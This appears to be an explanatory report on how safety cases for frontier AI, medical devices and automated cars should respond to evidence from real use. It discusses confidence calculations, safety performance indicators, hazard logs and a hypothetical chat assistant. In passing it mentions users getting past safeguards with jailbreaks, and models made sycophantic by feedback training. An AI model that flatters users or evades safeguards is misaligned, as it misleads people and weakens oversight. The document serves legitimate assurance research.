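They compare two defeaters of the seven-day claim. The first is that past attacks went undetected for many weeks. It has a probability of 0.75, an impact of 0.08 and an effort of 0.6, and scores 1.38. The second is evidence that staff would not follow the shutdown protocol under pressure. It has a probability of 0.65, an impact of 0.03 and an effort of 0.8, and scores 0.85. The team should investigate detection first because it has the higher score.

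Impact hardly affects this result because its values are so much smaller than the probabilities. Without it, the scores would be 1.25 and 0.81. Barrett and his co-authors recommend checking how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. Dividing by effort also favours investigations that need little effort. A minor doubt with a probability of 0.5, an impact of 0.01 and an effort of 0.1 would score 5.1 and rank above both. The formula has no term for how many people could be hurt, so a team that used it after an alarming usage finding would have to consider severity separately.

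### Invented numbers and shared causes

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, object that a confidence figure does not show how someone reached it. A confidence of 80% may come from reading 10,000 conversations or from a guess in a meeting. The calculation treats both the same way, and its result may look more precise than the underlying knowledge supports. They would mark a claim as uncertain unless the evidence for it is consistent, representative and trustworthy, or the developer can treat the claim as an assumption and control or monitor it.

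Some researchers still express confidence in numbers but represent ignorance separately. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies subjective logic to machine-learning components whose safety arguments need updating while they operate. Subjective logic divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Somebody still has to choose the initial values, but the division lets a developer distinguish having no data about long conversations from having mixed results.

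Dependence between the parts causes a different problem. Barrett and his co-authors note that the same staff and budget may support detection, updates to the safety case and shutdown. If a surge in use overloads the staff and confidence in each of these activities falls to 80%, the product method gives about 50% for the whole claim. But if the overload disrupts either all three activities or none of them, the product method counts one problem three times, and the correct figure is about 78%. If the three failures never coincide, confidence could be as low as 37%. The same seven inputs fit all three figures. Assessors can avoid the error by judging each part on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, but they must then understand how the parts affect one another.

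The broadest criticism comes from NASA. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 techniques, most of them more elaborate than the sum of doubts or the product. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then varied the example or its inputs to see whether the answers remained plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the 12. Only two had been assessed empirically, and supporters of the others had mostly offered a single example in which the answer looked reasonable.

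A counterexample shows that a technique is not always trustworthy, but the technique may still work better on average than unaided judgement. Graydon and Holloway argue that supporters would need controlled experiments or historical studies to establish this. Until such evidence exists, they advise against relying on such techniques to decide whether a critical system should enter service.

Many practitioners share their scepticism. Barrett and his co-authors cite interviews with 19 practitioners, in which 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. The work involved may be a smaller obstacle. Diemert and Weber estimate that three established methods would take between 13 and 26 hours for an argument with about 350 elements. They assume that judging each item of evidence takes five minutes on average, which seems optimistic for a question such as how an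 assistant treats distressed users.

### Numbers only for a sound case

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the techniques in the NASA study went wrong because they used probability both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure confidence in it. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first use logic to decide whether the argument is sound, and calculate probabilities only if it is. Bloomfield and Rushby have not yet shown that this solves the problem. In their 2024 report, they still planned to try Graydon and Holloway's examples once their own software was fully developed.

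Bloomfield and Rushby also place little trust in the absolute figures. Because the methods are generic and conservative, they would give low confidence even in modern aircraft, which have an excellent safety record. Bloomfield and Rushby use the numbers mainly to compare versions of an argument, find its weak areas, and decide how much effort a less critical system deserves. They recommend that a developer who wants to establish a failure rate make the rate part of the claim and argue for it directly. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* gives no confidence figure for its worked case because the case is still too immature.

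Under this position, an unresolved defeater makes the safety case unsound, so a strict assessment gives zero confidence to the challenged claim and therefore to the top-level claim. Bloomfield and Rushby's software still lets developers enter an intermediate value, which can help them see how the defeater might affect the rest of the case. A percentage has a firmer basis if the finding weakens some evidence but leaves it strong enough to support its claim, or if the developer has investigated the problem and accepted it as a residual risk. In the cyberattack example, the developer would first have to decide whether 80% confidence in detection is enough. If it is not, the 76.7% figure for the whole claim is meaningless.

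### Proportion and concealment

The main advantage of lowering confidence by degrees is that developers can match their response to the size of the drop. If confidence in one part falls from 99.3% to 98%, confidence in the seven-day claim falls by little more than one percentage point, and a few extra tests may be enough. A fall to 80% calls for much more. Developers of a widely used AI system will receive findings of both sorts all the time, and they can't give every one the same attention.

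The developer still needs a threshold for action. If it requires 95% confidence to keep the system running, the system can stay in use after the slip to 98% but not after a fall below 95%, so the decision is yes or no again. Neither Assurance 2.0 nor Barrett and his co-authors say where the threshold should be for frontier AI.

A single figure can also hide what has gone wrong. The product method gives 76.7% when confidence in detection has fallen to 80% and the other parts are nearly certain, but also when all seven parts are at 96.3%. In the first case the developer has one serious problem to repair, while in the second it may need better evidence throughout. Barrett and his co-authors therefore recommend showing executives separate ratings for the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument and the degree of scientific agreement, alongside any percentage.

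Averages conceal even more. One technique that Graydon and Holloway examined sets confidence in a claim to the weighted average of confidence in the parts that support it. Suppose the developer discovers that its shutdown protocol does not work at all. Confidence in that part falls to zero, while confidence in each of the other six stays at 99.3%. The sum-of-doubts and product methods both give zero for the whole claim. An average with equal weights gives 85%, and an executive who saw only that figure might leave the system running with no way to shut it down in time.

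## The view that assumptions should be named and monitored in advance

A developer can settle part of the dispute over new evidence before any arrives. While writing the safety case, it names the assumptions behind each claim and states what observation would show that the claim no longer holds. After release, it watches for that observation. The developer of the chat assistant, for example, could have written that its 20-turn tests are adequate as long as no more than 1% of conversations run longer. If it then found that 3% did, nobody would need to debate whether the finding mattered. A European code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a similar statement of the conditions that would invalidate a developer's reasoning.

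### From dynamic safety cases to UL 4600

Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli developed this idea in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015), using an example from aviation. A conventional safety case records what engineers had reason to believe when they approved a system. With a dynamic one, they also start by identifying the sources of uncertainty. They then keep checking their design assumptions against operational data and update their confidence in the affected claims, so that they can act before an accident.

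In *Dynamic Assurance Cases*, Denney, Menzies and Pai (2023) contrast dynamic safety cases, which are routinely updated, with the traditional attitude that an argument was invalid to begin with if it needs updating after the system enters service. Assurance 2.0 is close to the traditional attitude, since a doubt that appears after release may show that the case was never indefeasible.

*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) notes that the early research did not explain how to define the monitors, link their findings to the safety case, or respond to those findings. UL 4600, a 2020 safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, is more concrete because it requires developers to build safety performance indicators into their safety cases.

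Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who helped to write the standard, defines these indicators in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021). Each has a metric and a threshold, and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. The metric must be measured rather than derived from theory. Ride smoothness, for example, is a safety performance indicator only if a safety claim depends on it. A camera's 1% rate of missed objects does not qualify either until someone works out how many misses the vehicle can tolerate given its other sensors.

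If the metric crosses the threshold, the claim is false. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, the breach sustains an exact defeater that the developer wrote before release. A breach can occur without anyone being hurt. In *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020), Koopman imagines a car with two computers, either of which can drive it if the other fails. In their safety calculations, the engineers assumed that a computer fails once a year, but one of them is failing every ten minutes. The passengers may notice nothing all day, because the other computer takes over each time. But the assumption is wrong, and both computers will fail together much sooner than the engineers calculated.

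Some claims in a safety case can be checked only with data from the whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within that limit, so the operator has to examine every vehicle's record to find out whether there have been too many. Ratiu and colleagues treat each breach as a latent defect in the safety case that someone must analyse, even when other safety mechanisms contain the failure.

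UL 4600 distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of collisions, from leading indicators, such as near misses, which can give warning before a serious loss. It does not allow developers to rely on lagging indicators alone. It also highly recommends comparing the two, because leading indicators that fail to predict losses need recalibrating.

Monitoring also affects how much a developer must establish before release. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), Koopman and Wagner argue that no affordable amount of testing will remove the uncertainty about rare events. An event that occurs on average once per 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 million miles of driving. They would let a developer release a car with less confidence than traditional methods require if the evidence supports a reasonable expectation of safety and the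 developer commits to stricter monitoring afterwards. The developer would have to respond to every incident, including near misses. They also warn against setting low standards for release and relying on later updates to fix the problems.

### One indicator, from claim to response

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* includes a complete example run in a driving simulator. The claim concerns how well a car's software detects traffic cones around highway construction sites. The evidence at design time is a test in which the software found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a detection rate of 95.66%.

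The metric is the share of nearby cones that the software misses in each frame, and a frame counts as a violation if that share is at least 50%. A monitor counts the violations in every ten frames and expresses the result as belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Two violations in ten frames give 67% belief that the indicator holds, 17% disbelief and 17% uncertainty. Ten frames without a violation give 83% belief, and the remaining 17% is uncertainty because ten frames are few.

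The monitor then updates confidence in the claim. Violations lower confidence immediately, while frames without violations raise it gradually. In one simulated scene, the software missed several cones, probably because they were partly hidden. Confidence fell and then slowly recovered.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* suggests that the fleet's operator could add human oversight or keep the cars out of similar situations, and that engineers could collect more data and retrain the software. To avoid constant switching back and forth, the operator could act only when the drop in confidence persists. Ratiu and colleagues want someone to find the root cause of every breach. Their possible restrictions include lowering speeds, keeping the cars out of certain areas and, in an extreme case, grounding the fleet. The developer must also update the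 safety case and, where necessary, the indicators.

The cone example also shows that the choice of metric and threshold matters a great deal. Software that missed 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, even though its detection rate would have fallen from about 96% to 60%. But if a frame contains only one cone, missing it is a violation, and software that still detects 95.66% of cones would do this about once in every 23 such frames. Koopman's rule that a breach falsifies the claim therefore works only if the threshold matches the claim.

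Frames with no cones count as successes, so driving down an empty road raises confidence that the software can detect cones. The developer of the chat assistant would make a similar mistake if it counted conversations about recipes as evidence that the assistant handles distressed users safely.

A simulator has a record of where every cone is, but a real car has no such record to check its sensors against. Koopman suggests using three types of sensor and measuring how often one disagrees with the other two. A chat assistant's developer might have a second model review conversations, although that model would also make mistakes.

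### Versions for AI systems

*Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers reusable templates, including a "continuous-evolution pattern" for systems that change often. The pattern's top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. The developer supports this claim by showing that it followed a formal change procedure, that the new version performs no worse on safety tests than the old one, and that the safety performance indicators remain within limits declared in advance.

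The pattern responds to changes in the system, such as retraining, new data or a connection to new tools. People can start using a system differently without any of these changes. The indicators may show the effects of a new use between updates, but only if they measure something the use affects.

Lee and colleagues have not tested this pattern. Their case study applies a different one to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, the rate of inconsistency was 2.8% for an AI model working with a human reviewer and 3.0% for two human reviewers. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a safety case up to date for a frontier AI system would require tools and standards that do not yet exist, partly because a system in operation produces so much evidence.

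*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) proposes to automate much of this work. Each piece of safety evidence becomes a machine-readable record containing the property measured, the metric, the result, a description, a link to the evidence and the context where it applies. Software combines the records by fixed rules. In Zhao's example, a chatbot draws its answers from 8,000 documents with an accuracy score of 0.95. When the developer adds 2,000 documents that score 0.80, the software calculates the weighted average, 0.92, and records it for the enlarged collection.

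In the same example, the chatbot's rate of factual errors rises from 2% to 5% after several weeks in service, probably because users have begun to ask about topics that the documents cover poorly. This exceeds the 3% limit, so the software alerts an engineer. Because the rate has also passed 4%, the software automatically restores the previous version of the chatbot.

Here a monitor detects a new use that nobody named in advance, because the use affects something the developer was already measuring. The automatic response is less convincing, because the users' questions have changed and the previous version would get the same questions, perhaps with fewer documents to answer them. Zhao describes a prototype and this one illustrative walk-through, but doesn't measure how many real problems the framework catches or how many false alarms it raises. For what is hard to measure, Zhao suggests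 a signed human review that the software cannot replace.

### Recording what would reopen a question

Gohar and colleagues' *Defeater Cards* addresses a more basic problem. Teams often record a doubt in too little detail for anyone else to reassess it later. The researchers surveyed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and designed a one-page card based on the questions what, why, who, when, where and how. They tried it on two physical systems: a small drone and a molecular program. The program is a set of DNA strands that carry out logical operations and might one day help deliver drugs.

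The drone combines radio signals, radar and cameras to detect other aircraft. Its safety case assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one, but when the sensors disagree, the drone may alternate between avoiding an object and ignoring it. Four kinds of information on the card are especially relevant to later evidence of use. The right-hand column gives possible entries for the hypothetical chat assistant.

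| Information | Drone card | Possible card for the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Triggering event | Mixed visibility, such as glare near the horizon or partial cloud | Distressed users continue past the 20 turns that the tests covered |
| Operating context | Daytime flights beyond the pilot's line of sight | Free public access, with no limit on the length of a conversation |
| Re-evaluation trigger | None given | More than 1% of conversations exceed 20 turns |
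| Residual risk | The drone may still miss another aircraft, so it needs cautious alerts and emergency procedures | The assistant may still fail to recognise distress late in a conversation |

Re-evaluation triggers are among the 16 criteria, but the template has no separate field for them. They belong under "monitoring and mitigation", where the drone card describes a way to keep the camera from pointing too close to the sun but not what should make the team look at the problem again. A developer that wants to learn from usage evidence would do better to make the triggers a required field.

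Gohar and colleagues recommend the cards first for teams whose safety case passes from its developers to separate maintainers, but they have not yet studied how such teams would use the cards. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team documents many minor doubts to make its case look robust but leaves out the serious ones.

### Changes that nobody specified

The main objection to this approach is that developers can monitor only what they thought of in advance. Gohar and colleagues criticise existing continuous monitoring frameworks because they "require pre-specified triggers" and do not support changes of context. Their criticism applies to unforeseen uses, which are changes of context.

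Suppose people start pasting a relative's messages into the chat assistant and asking whether the relative is suicidal. The conversations are short and the users are calm, so the assistant's indicators, which track long conversations and replies to distressed users, all stay within their limits. Yet a wrong answer could lead a family to ignore an emergency. The safety case contains no claim about judging the mental state of someone outside the conversation, and under Koopman's definition, a metric without a claim cannot be a safety performance indicator.

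Ratiu and colleagues argue for using indicators but raise the same objection themselves, recognising that in a complex and changing world, perhaps no set of indicators can detect enough of the ways a safety case may fail. A developer also cannot rely on software that looks for unusual data. *Detection of unknown unknowns in autonomous systems* (2026) argues that some situations missing from development and testing produce data with the same distribution as normal operation. Most existing detectors look for a shift in the distribution, so they are poorly suited to finding these situations.

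One reply is to place indicators where many different causes would have an effect. *DRSPI* (2022) proposes calculating indicators for detailed subclaims while an automated vehicle is running, so that an unforeseen situation can breach an indicator before it causes an accident. Zhao's error rate works similarly. Neither would help with the relative's messages unless the developer was already checking the quality of the assistant's advice in ordinary conversations.

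### Counting surprises

In *Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), Koopman proposes a more direct answer, counting surprises whatever they turn out to be. Software engineers have long used the rate at which they find bugs to estimate how many remain. Koopman applies the same reasoning to gaps in the requirements and to conditions the designers did not know about. Investigators first have to separate these surprises from ordinary design mistakes. If true surprises become more frequent, the system may have become worse at handling the unknown, or its environment may have changed.

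For a self-driving car, possible signs of a surprise include an object that the software identifies with low confidence or keeps reclassifying. The developer of a chat assistant could count conversations that fit no known category of use. The count would have to include harmless conversations, since Koopman warns against dismissing a surprise just because it did no immediate damage.

A low count of surprising uses is less reassuring for a system with many users. Suppose the developer examines 100,000 conversations from a trial and finds no surprising uses. It can be 95% confident that they occur in fewer than about three conversations in 100,000. With ten million conversations a day, that would still allow up to about 300 surprises. The estimate also assumes that the public will behave like the people in the trial, and a new use would break that assumption.

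Ratiu and colleagues propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One detects losses that occur without warning from a breach lower in the safety case. Another detects new breaches of an indicator that arrive before the team has finished analysing the earlier ones, a sign that the team can no longer keep up. The researchers have not yet validated these measures, and the first works only after a loss has occurred.

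Developers can also search for new uses without waiting for a count to rise. Lee and colleagues' "discovery-driven" pattern is based on the assumption that nobody can list every hazard before release. It limits the safety claim to a stated context, such as one group of users or type of task. When testing reveals a new risk, the developer explains the cause, adds a mitigation and measures whether the remaining risk is below a threshold. In *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025) expect some assumptions about how people interact with AI to prove wrong once the system is in use. They combine repeated assessments with a search for signals that should prompt a revision between them.

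A developer that names its assumptions in advance knows which claim has failed when an indicator crosses its threshold. Open-ended discovery lacks some of this advantage. If someone discovers, for example, that families are asking the assistant about suicidal relatives, the developer still has to work out whether any claim in the safety case depended on people not doing so.

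## The view that a new use is a hazard to be managed

A developer that discovers families asking its assistant about suicidal relatives could deal with the danger first and leave the safety argument alone. It would record the new use as a hazard, estimate how likely it is to hurt someone and how badly, and reduce the risk. It would periodically check that the remaining risks together are still acceptable, and reopen the argument only if they were not. Manufacturers of medical devices and cars already handle many surprises in roughly this way. AI developers have another reason to do so, because their products have so many users.

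### How a manufacturer handles a new hazard

Engineers usually keep a hazard log, which Feakins and colleagues describe as a tool for tracking the hazards that an organisation must mitigate. They can use a linked tracking system to assign actions for each unacceptable hazard. AI developers more often write threat models, which serve a similar purpose and describe ways a system could cause harm.

ISO 14971 (International Organization for Standardization, 2019) sets out a full procedure for managing the risks of medical devices. The standard leaves the manufacturer to decide what level of risk it will accept. The manufacturer does this before analysing any hazards, which helps keep its later judgements objective. After release, it must collect information from users, suppliers and public sources, because modelling cannot replace experience with a real device in use. *Production, post-production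 and the new ISO 14971*, a guide from the British standards body BSI, stresses that the manufacturer must actively seek this information rather than wait for it.

The manufacturer then checks whether the information reveals a previously unrecognised hazard or a known risk that is no longer acceptable. It also checks whether the device's benefits no longer outweigh its overall risk, and whether the state of the art has changed, for example because a safer technology is now available. If any of these is true, it reviews its records, decides which risks to assess or reassess, and considers what to do about devices already on the market.

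The developer of the chat assistant could follow the same steps. The hazard is that the assistant wrongly reassures a family, which then ignores an emergency. The severity is high because someone could die. To estimate the likelihood, the developer needs to know how many families ask such questions and how often the answers are wrong. ISO does not require a numerical estimate, but a manufacturer that can't calculate a probability must still address the hazard.

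The standard lists ways to reduce a risk in order of priority. A safer design comes first, so the developer might train the assistant not to judge from someone's messages whether that person is suicidal, and to explain how to get help. Protective measures come second, such as a filter that detects these requests and displays the number of a crisis line. Warnings come last, since people may not follow them. The developer must verify that it has made the change and that the change reduces the risk, and must look for new hazards that the change creates. For example, an assistant that refuses to discuss the messages at all could leave a worried parent without advice.

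If the risk is still too high and the manufacturer cannot practicably reduce it further, the standard allows weighing it against the benefits of the intended use, but not against business advantages. The manufacturer must also consider all the remaining risks together, because they may be unacceptable in combination even if each is acceptable alone. BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices* recommends regular reviews that compare the assumptions made before release with later data, and extra reviews when new risks emerge. AI developers' periodic risk reports could serve a similar purpose.

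### Driving scenarios that nobody foresaw

A second standard, ISO 21448, goes further and makes the expectation of surprises part of the decision to release. ISO (2022) wrote it for driver assistance and automated driving, where a car can behave dangerously even when no part has failed. For example, a working camera may not recognise what is in front of it. The standard calls the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings the "safety of the intended functionality", and notes that the problem is particularly relevant to machine learning.

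The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. As the automotive standards organisation ASAM summarises the goal in *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD*, the manufacturer has to prove that the car behaves safely in known scenarios and is sufficiently unlikely to meet further unknown, unsafe ones. It does not have to show that none exist. The 2022 edition of the standard added a clause on the period after release, including a process for evaluating and resolving problems. Once drivers run into an unknown hazardous scenario, it becomes a known one, and engineers can modify the system, restrict when it operates or have it hand control back to the driver.

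One of the standard's examples is a highway driving system with a camera that checks whether the driver is paying attention. Suppose the manufacturer learns from fleet data that the camera fails to detect when drivers in mirrored sunglasses look away. Nobody had listed this scenario, but the manufacturer had allowed for some unknown hazards when it released the car. The engineers therefore have something to fix, but the discovery doesn't show that the decision to release was wrong.

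This approach does not transfer completely to AI. The standard covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee but excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. A general-purpose assistant's intended use is so broad that it is hard to tell which actions clearly violate it. Its developer also cannot exclude deliberate misuse, which is one of the main risks that a safety case for frontier AI has to cover.

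### New uses at the scale of AI products

Suppose a product has a billion weekly users, and each week one in a million of them finds a use that the developer did not foresee, which makes 1,000 new uses a week. If formally reopening the safety case took one reviewer two days each time, the developer would need 400 full-time reviewers. If it also had to take the system offline during each review, the system would never run. Reviewers who constantly see harmless cases may also start to approve them out of habit, and could easily miss a dangerous one. A hazard log lets the developer deal with most new uses in minutes and save its experts for the few that could seriously hurt someone.

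Some safety cases also depend on how the developer responds to problems, and a new problem does not contradict them. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, outlines one. A hypothetical developer first has testers attack its safeguards to estimate how much effort a malicious user would need to get past them. It uses the results to model how far the safeguards deter real misuse, and therefore how much risk remains. After release, the developer continues to measure the risk, for example by paying people to report new jailbreaks. If the estimated risk becomes unacceptable, it promptly improves the safeguards or changes the deployment.

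AISI expects people to find new ways around the safeguards, so a new jailbreak does not by itself show that the safety case is wrong. The case depends on the developer finding and fixing such problems before they do too much harm.

### Leveson's criticism of safety cases

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to relying on an argument for safety at all. After advising the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, she wrote *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) to oppose regulation based on safety cases in the United States. Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In her slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, she argues that one can always produce evidence that something is safe, whether it is or not. People trying to prove a system safe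 will concentrate on evidence that it is.

The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave's verdict that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers" and was "virtually worthless as a safety tool". MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the same accident to illustrate a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

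This criticism applies with some force to evidence of new uses. If a developer asks whether the families' questions undermine its safety case, it has a strong incentive to conclude that they do not, whereas asking how those questions could lead to a death at least makes it look for harm. As an alternative, Leveson points to MIL-STD-882, a US military standard that requires developers to identify, track and control hazards throughout a system's life. Her slides also describe a missile defence review like the one that Barrett and his co-authors cite. In many of the possible accidental launches that the review identified, every component was working as intended, and the findings delayed deployment and testing for six months.

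Leveson (2014), in the mailing-list discussion *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, adds that regulators would need too many experts to judge whatever argument a company chose to make. Norway had about 100 staff checking 105 offshore installations, while the United States had around 60 inspectors for 3,500. Repeatedly reopening an AI safety case would similarly strain a small supply of qualified reviewers.

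Defenders of safety cases accept part of this. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins call the risk of confirmation bias a credible criticism. Peter Wilkinson, who helped develop the UK's offshore safety case system, agrees in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, but he thinks the remedy is rigorous challenge by a regulator. He also accepts Leveson's point that it is hard to provide evidence that something is safe, but replies that prescriptive rules have the same problem, since they amount to a promise that anyone who follows them will be safe. He cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the view that the UK's system improved the identification and control of hazards. For some companies, writing a safety case was the first time they had thought so systematically about their operations.

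In a later message, Leveson replies that following a required process is not subject to confirmation bias, because the company does not choose which evidence to present. This seems too strong for a hazard log. Someone still has to decide whether a finding is relevant to safety and how likely the harm is, and a developer that wants to keep its product running could rate the danger to the families as low.

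Accident records don't settle the dispute either. Leveson notes that civil aviation, which she classes as prescriptively regulated, has one of the best safety records. But she warns that attributing differences in accident rates to methods of regulation is "dicey at best", since culture, technology and politics also affect those rates.

### A safety case built on hazards

Feakins, Habli and Morgan want to keep safety cases but change what goes into them. They object that AI safety cases concentrate on release and show too little of the risk management that should come before the argument. The result could be what engineers call "paper safety", a document that only confirms what its writers already wanted to say.

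Their proposal starts with a list of hazardous events. For each one, the developer first tries to eliminate the hazard. If it can't, it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm and documents the residual risk. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept that risk or reduce it further. Under a principle from British safety law, the owner may stop when further reduction would take effort grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

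Feakins and colleagues apply these steps to a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model learns this from training data too large for the developer to remove every trace of it, so the developer trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. Because this works imperfectly, the developer adds deliberative alignment, which teaches the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. Training on human feedback can also make a model more sycophantic, or inclined to tell people what they want to hear, and the risk owner may decide to accept that risk.

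A log of this kind can include harms that many frontier AI safety cases omit. In the longer version of their paper, Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known problem, such as giving a model the wrong goal, becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who decides that. If a safety case covers only catastrophes, the families' questions don't contradict it, however many people are hurt, but a hazard log would still require the developer to act.

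However, their proposal does not support leaving the argument closed. They describe safety cases as dynamic documents. In their sample argument, they reason from a list of identified hazardous events to the conclusion that the system will not lead to a catastrophe. That step needs a justification, which they label confidence in the "completeness & relevance" of the list. A new and sufficiently dangerous use could show that the list was incomplete, just as a critic could challenge the claim that an electrician needed to check only the bulb, switch and wiring.

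### The premises of "we find and fix problems quickly"

A claim about the developer's response also rests on premises that evidence of use can defeat. Suppose the developer of the chat assistant claims that unforeseen uses will seriously harm no more than 50 people a year. The developer assumes that 20 new harmful uses will appear each year and that each will harm one person every ten days until it is fixed. It expects to find 19 within ten days and fix each in another four, and it expects the remaining one to go unnoticed for 180 days.

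Each use that the developer promptly finds lasts 14 days and harms 1.4 people on average, and the one it misses harms 18. The expected total is 19 × 1.4 + 18, or about 45 people a year. The table shows how this total changes when only one assumption changes. In the rows with more new uses, the developer still misses one in 20.

| What the evidence shows | People harmed per year |
|---|---|
| Everything is as assumed | 45 |
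| 21 new harmful uses appear, not 20 | 47 |
| A fix takes eight days, not four | 52 |
| 30 new harmful uses appear, not 20 | 67 |
| Each use harms someone every five days, not every ten | 89 |
| The developer misses four of the 20 uses, not one | 94 |

One additional hazard does not disprove the claim, so the developer can log and fix it. But any of the last four findings breaks the limit, even if the developer eventually fixes every problem. A manufacturer that follows ISO 21448 can similarly accommodate the discovery about sunglasses, but a long run of such discoveries would show that unknown hazardous scenarios were more common than it had estimated when it released the car.

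The same finding can be both a new hazard and evidence about how well the developer's process works. Suppose a developer learns from old logs that families had been asking about suicidal relatives for seven months before anyone noticed. It has a hazard to control and an example of slow detection. Four such delays in a year would be inconsistent with its assumptions about detection, though one would not. A developer that records only the hazard may never notice the pattern, so each entry in the hazard log should include when the use began, when someone found it and when the fix took effect.

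Detection is probably the hardest of these premises to support, because the developer cannot directly count the uses it has missed. Its detection methods may also work well for only one kind of problem. A reward for reporting jailbreaks attracts people who can get past safeguards, but the families are not trying to get past anything. AISI notes that developers may need to revisit their assumptions and threat models continuously as conditions change.

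Fixing problems quickly also helps little when a single incident would be too many. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues, for example, concerns events with 1,000 or more deaths, and the safety claim would still be false if the developer fixed the problem a week after such an event. The developer would need to show that it can detect and stop a dangerous use before anyone completes it, which is a much stronger premise than a short average repair time.

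In the same discussion as Leveson, Andrew Rae of the University of York doubted that industries consistently use safety cases properly, and he compared the method to a car. The car may be extremely safe below 40 miles per hour, he wrote, but if everyone always drives it at 50, he must at some point stop insisting that it is safe. His example also fits new uses, although he was not writing about them. If most people use a product in a way that its safety assessment did not cover, the assessment may no longer apply. The 2000 edition of the medical standard allowed for this possibility. According to Outsourced Pharma's *Closing The Loop On Risk Management With ISO 14971:2019*, manufacturers had to check for unrecognised hazards and, separately, ask whether the original assessment was "otherwise invalidated". The 2019 list no longer contains those words, but manufacturers must still evaluate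 how new safety information affects their earlier risk management work, and top management must consider the results when it reviews the process.

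## When a new use undermines a premise and when it only adds a hazard

A new use undermines a safety case if the argument, as written, would no longer support its top claim. If the argument would still support it, the developer has at most a new hazard to control. Many findings are easy to sort this way, but it is harder when the developer has claimed to know every hazard, or when the claim is about average behaviour, because whether a use defeats that kind of claim can depend on how often it occurs.

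### Sorting a finding in four steps

Bloomfield and colleagues leave people to judge whether a defeater bears on a particular part of an argument. A developer could make that judgement in four steps:

1. State the pattern as a claim that is either true or false. "Some people talk to the assistant for ages" is too vague. "0.5% of conversations with distressed users run past 20 turns" is precise enough to check.
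2. Find every part of the safety case that the pattern bears on, including definitions, assumptions and sideclaims as well as test results.
3. Suppose that the pattern is real, and ask whether the argument still supports the top claim without any changes.
4. Classify the finding. If the argument still works, the finding is either a use that the case already covers or a new hazard. If it does not, the finding is a defeater that rebuts a claim, undermines some evidence or undercuts an inference.

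The third step is easy to get wrong because people who know a system well can usually think of a new reason why it is still safe, for example that most long conversations are role-playing games. They may be right, but that reason is not in the safety case, and nobody has reviewed it or gathered evidence for it. So the answer to the third step is still no, and the developer has to add the new reason to the argument.

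The classification in the fourth step helps the developer choose a repair. If a finding rebuts a claim, the developer must change the system or claim less. If it undermines the evidence, the developer should repeat the tests properly. If the tests were sound but the inference from them was not, the developer needs a different kind of test or a narrower claim, because repeating the same tests would achieve nothing.

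### Four findings about the chat assistant

Suppose the top claim for the chat assistant is that it is safe enough for public release. The developer lists three hazards: the assistant could encourage a distressed user to self-harm, give dangerous medical advice, or help someone plan violence. The developer argues that each risk is low enough and adds a sideclaim that the list is complete. For the first hazard, the developer claims that no more than 0.12% of conversations with distressed users contain a seriously harmful reply. In a very large set of test conversations, each up to 20 turns long, 0.1% contained one. Another sideclaim is that the test conversations are representative of real ones.

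During exam season, the developer sees in the logs that thousands of students are writing to the assistant late at night, panicking about their results. Nobody considered students when writing the safety case. But their conversations are short, and the tests included people who were distressed about money, work and study. The argument is as strong as before, so the developer can record the use and leave the safety case unchanged.

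The logs also contain the families' questions about suicidal relatives. These questions do not affect the claim about distressed users or the evidence for it, but the danger of a wrong answer is a new hazard because it is not on the hazard list. Whether it is also a defeater depends on how the developer worded the claim that the list was complete.

The third finding is that 0.5% of conversations with distressed users run past 20 turns, and some past 300. The test results are still valid, but this finding gives reason to doubt the inference from them to the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests the term "contextual doubt" for uncertainty that comes from a system's surroundings, which the developer does not control. Such doubts limit where an argument applies, even if its writers tested correctly.

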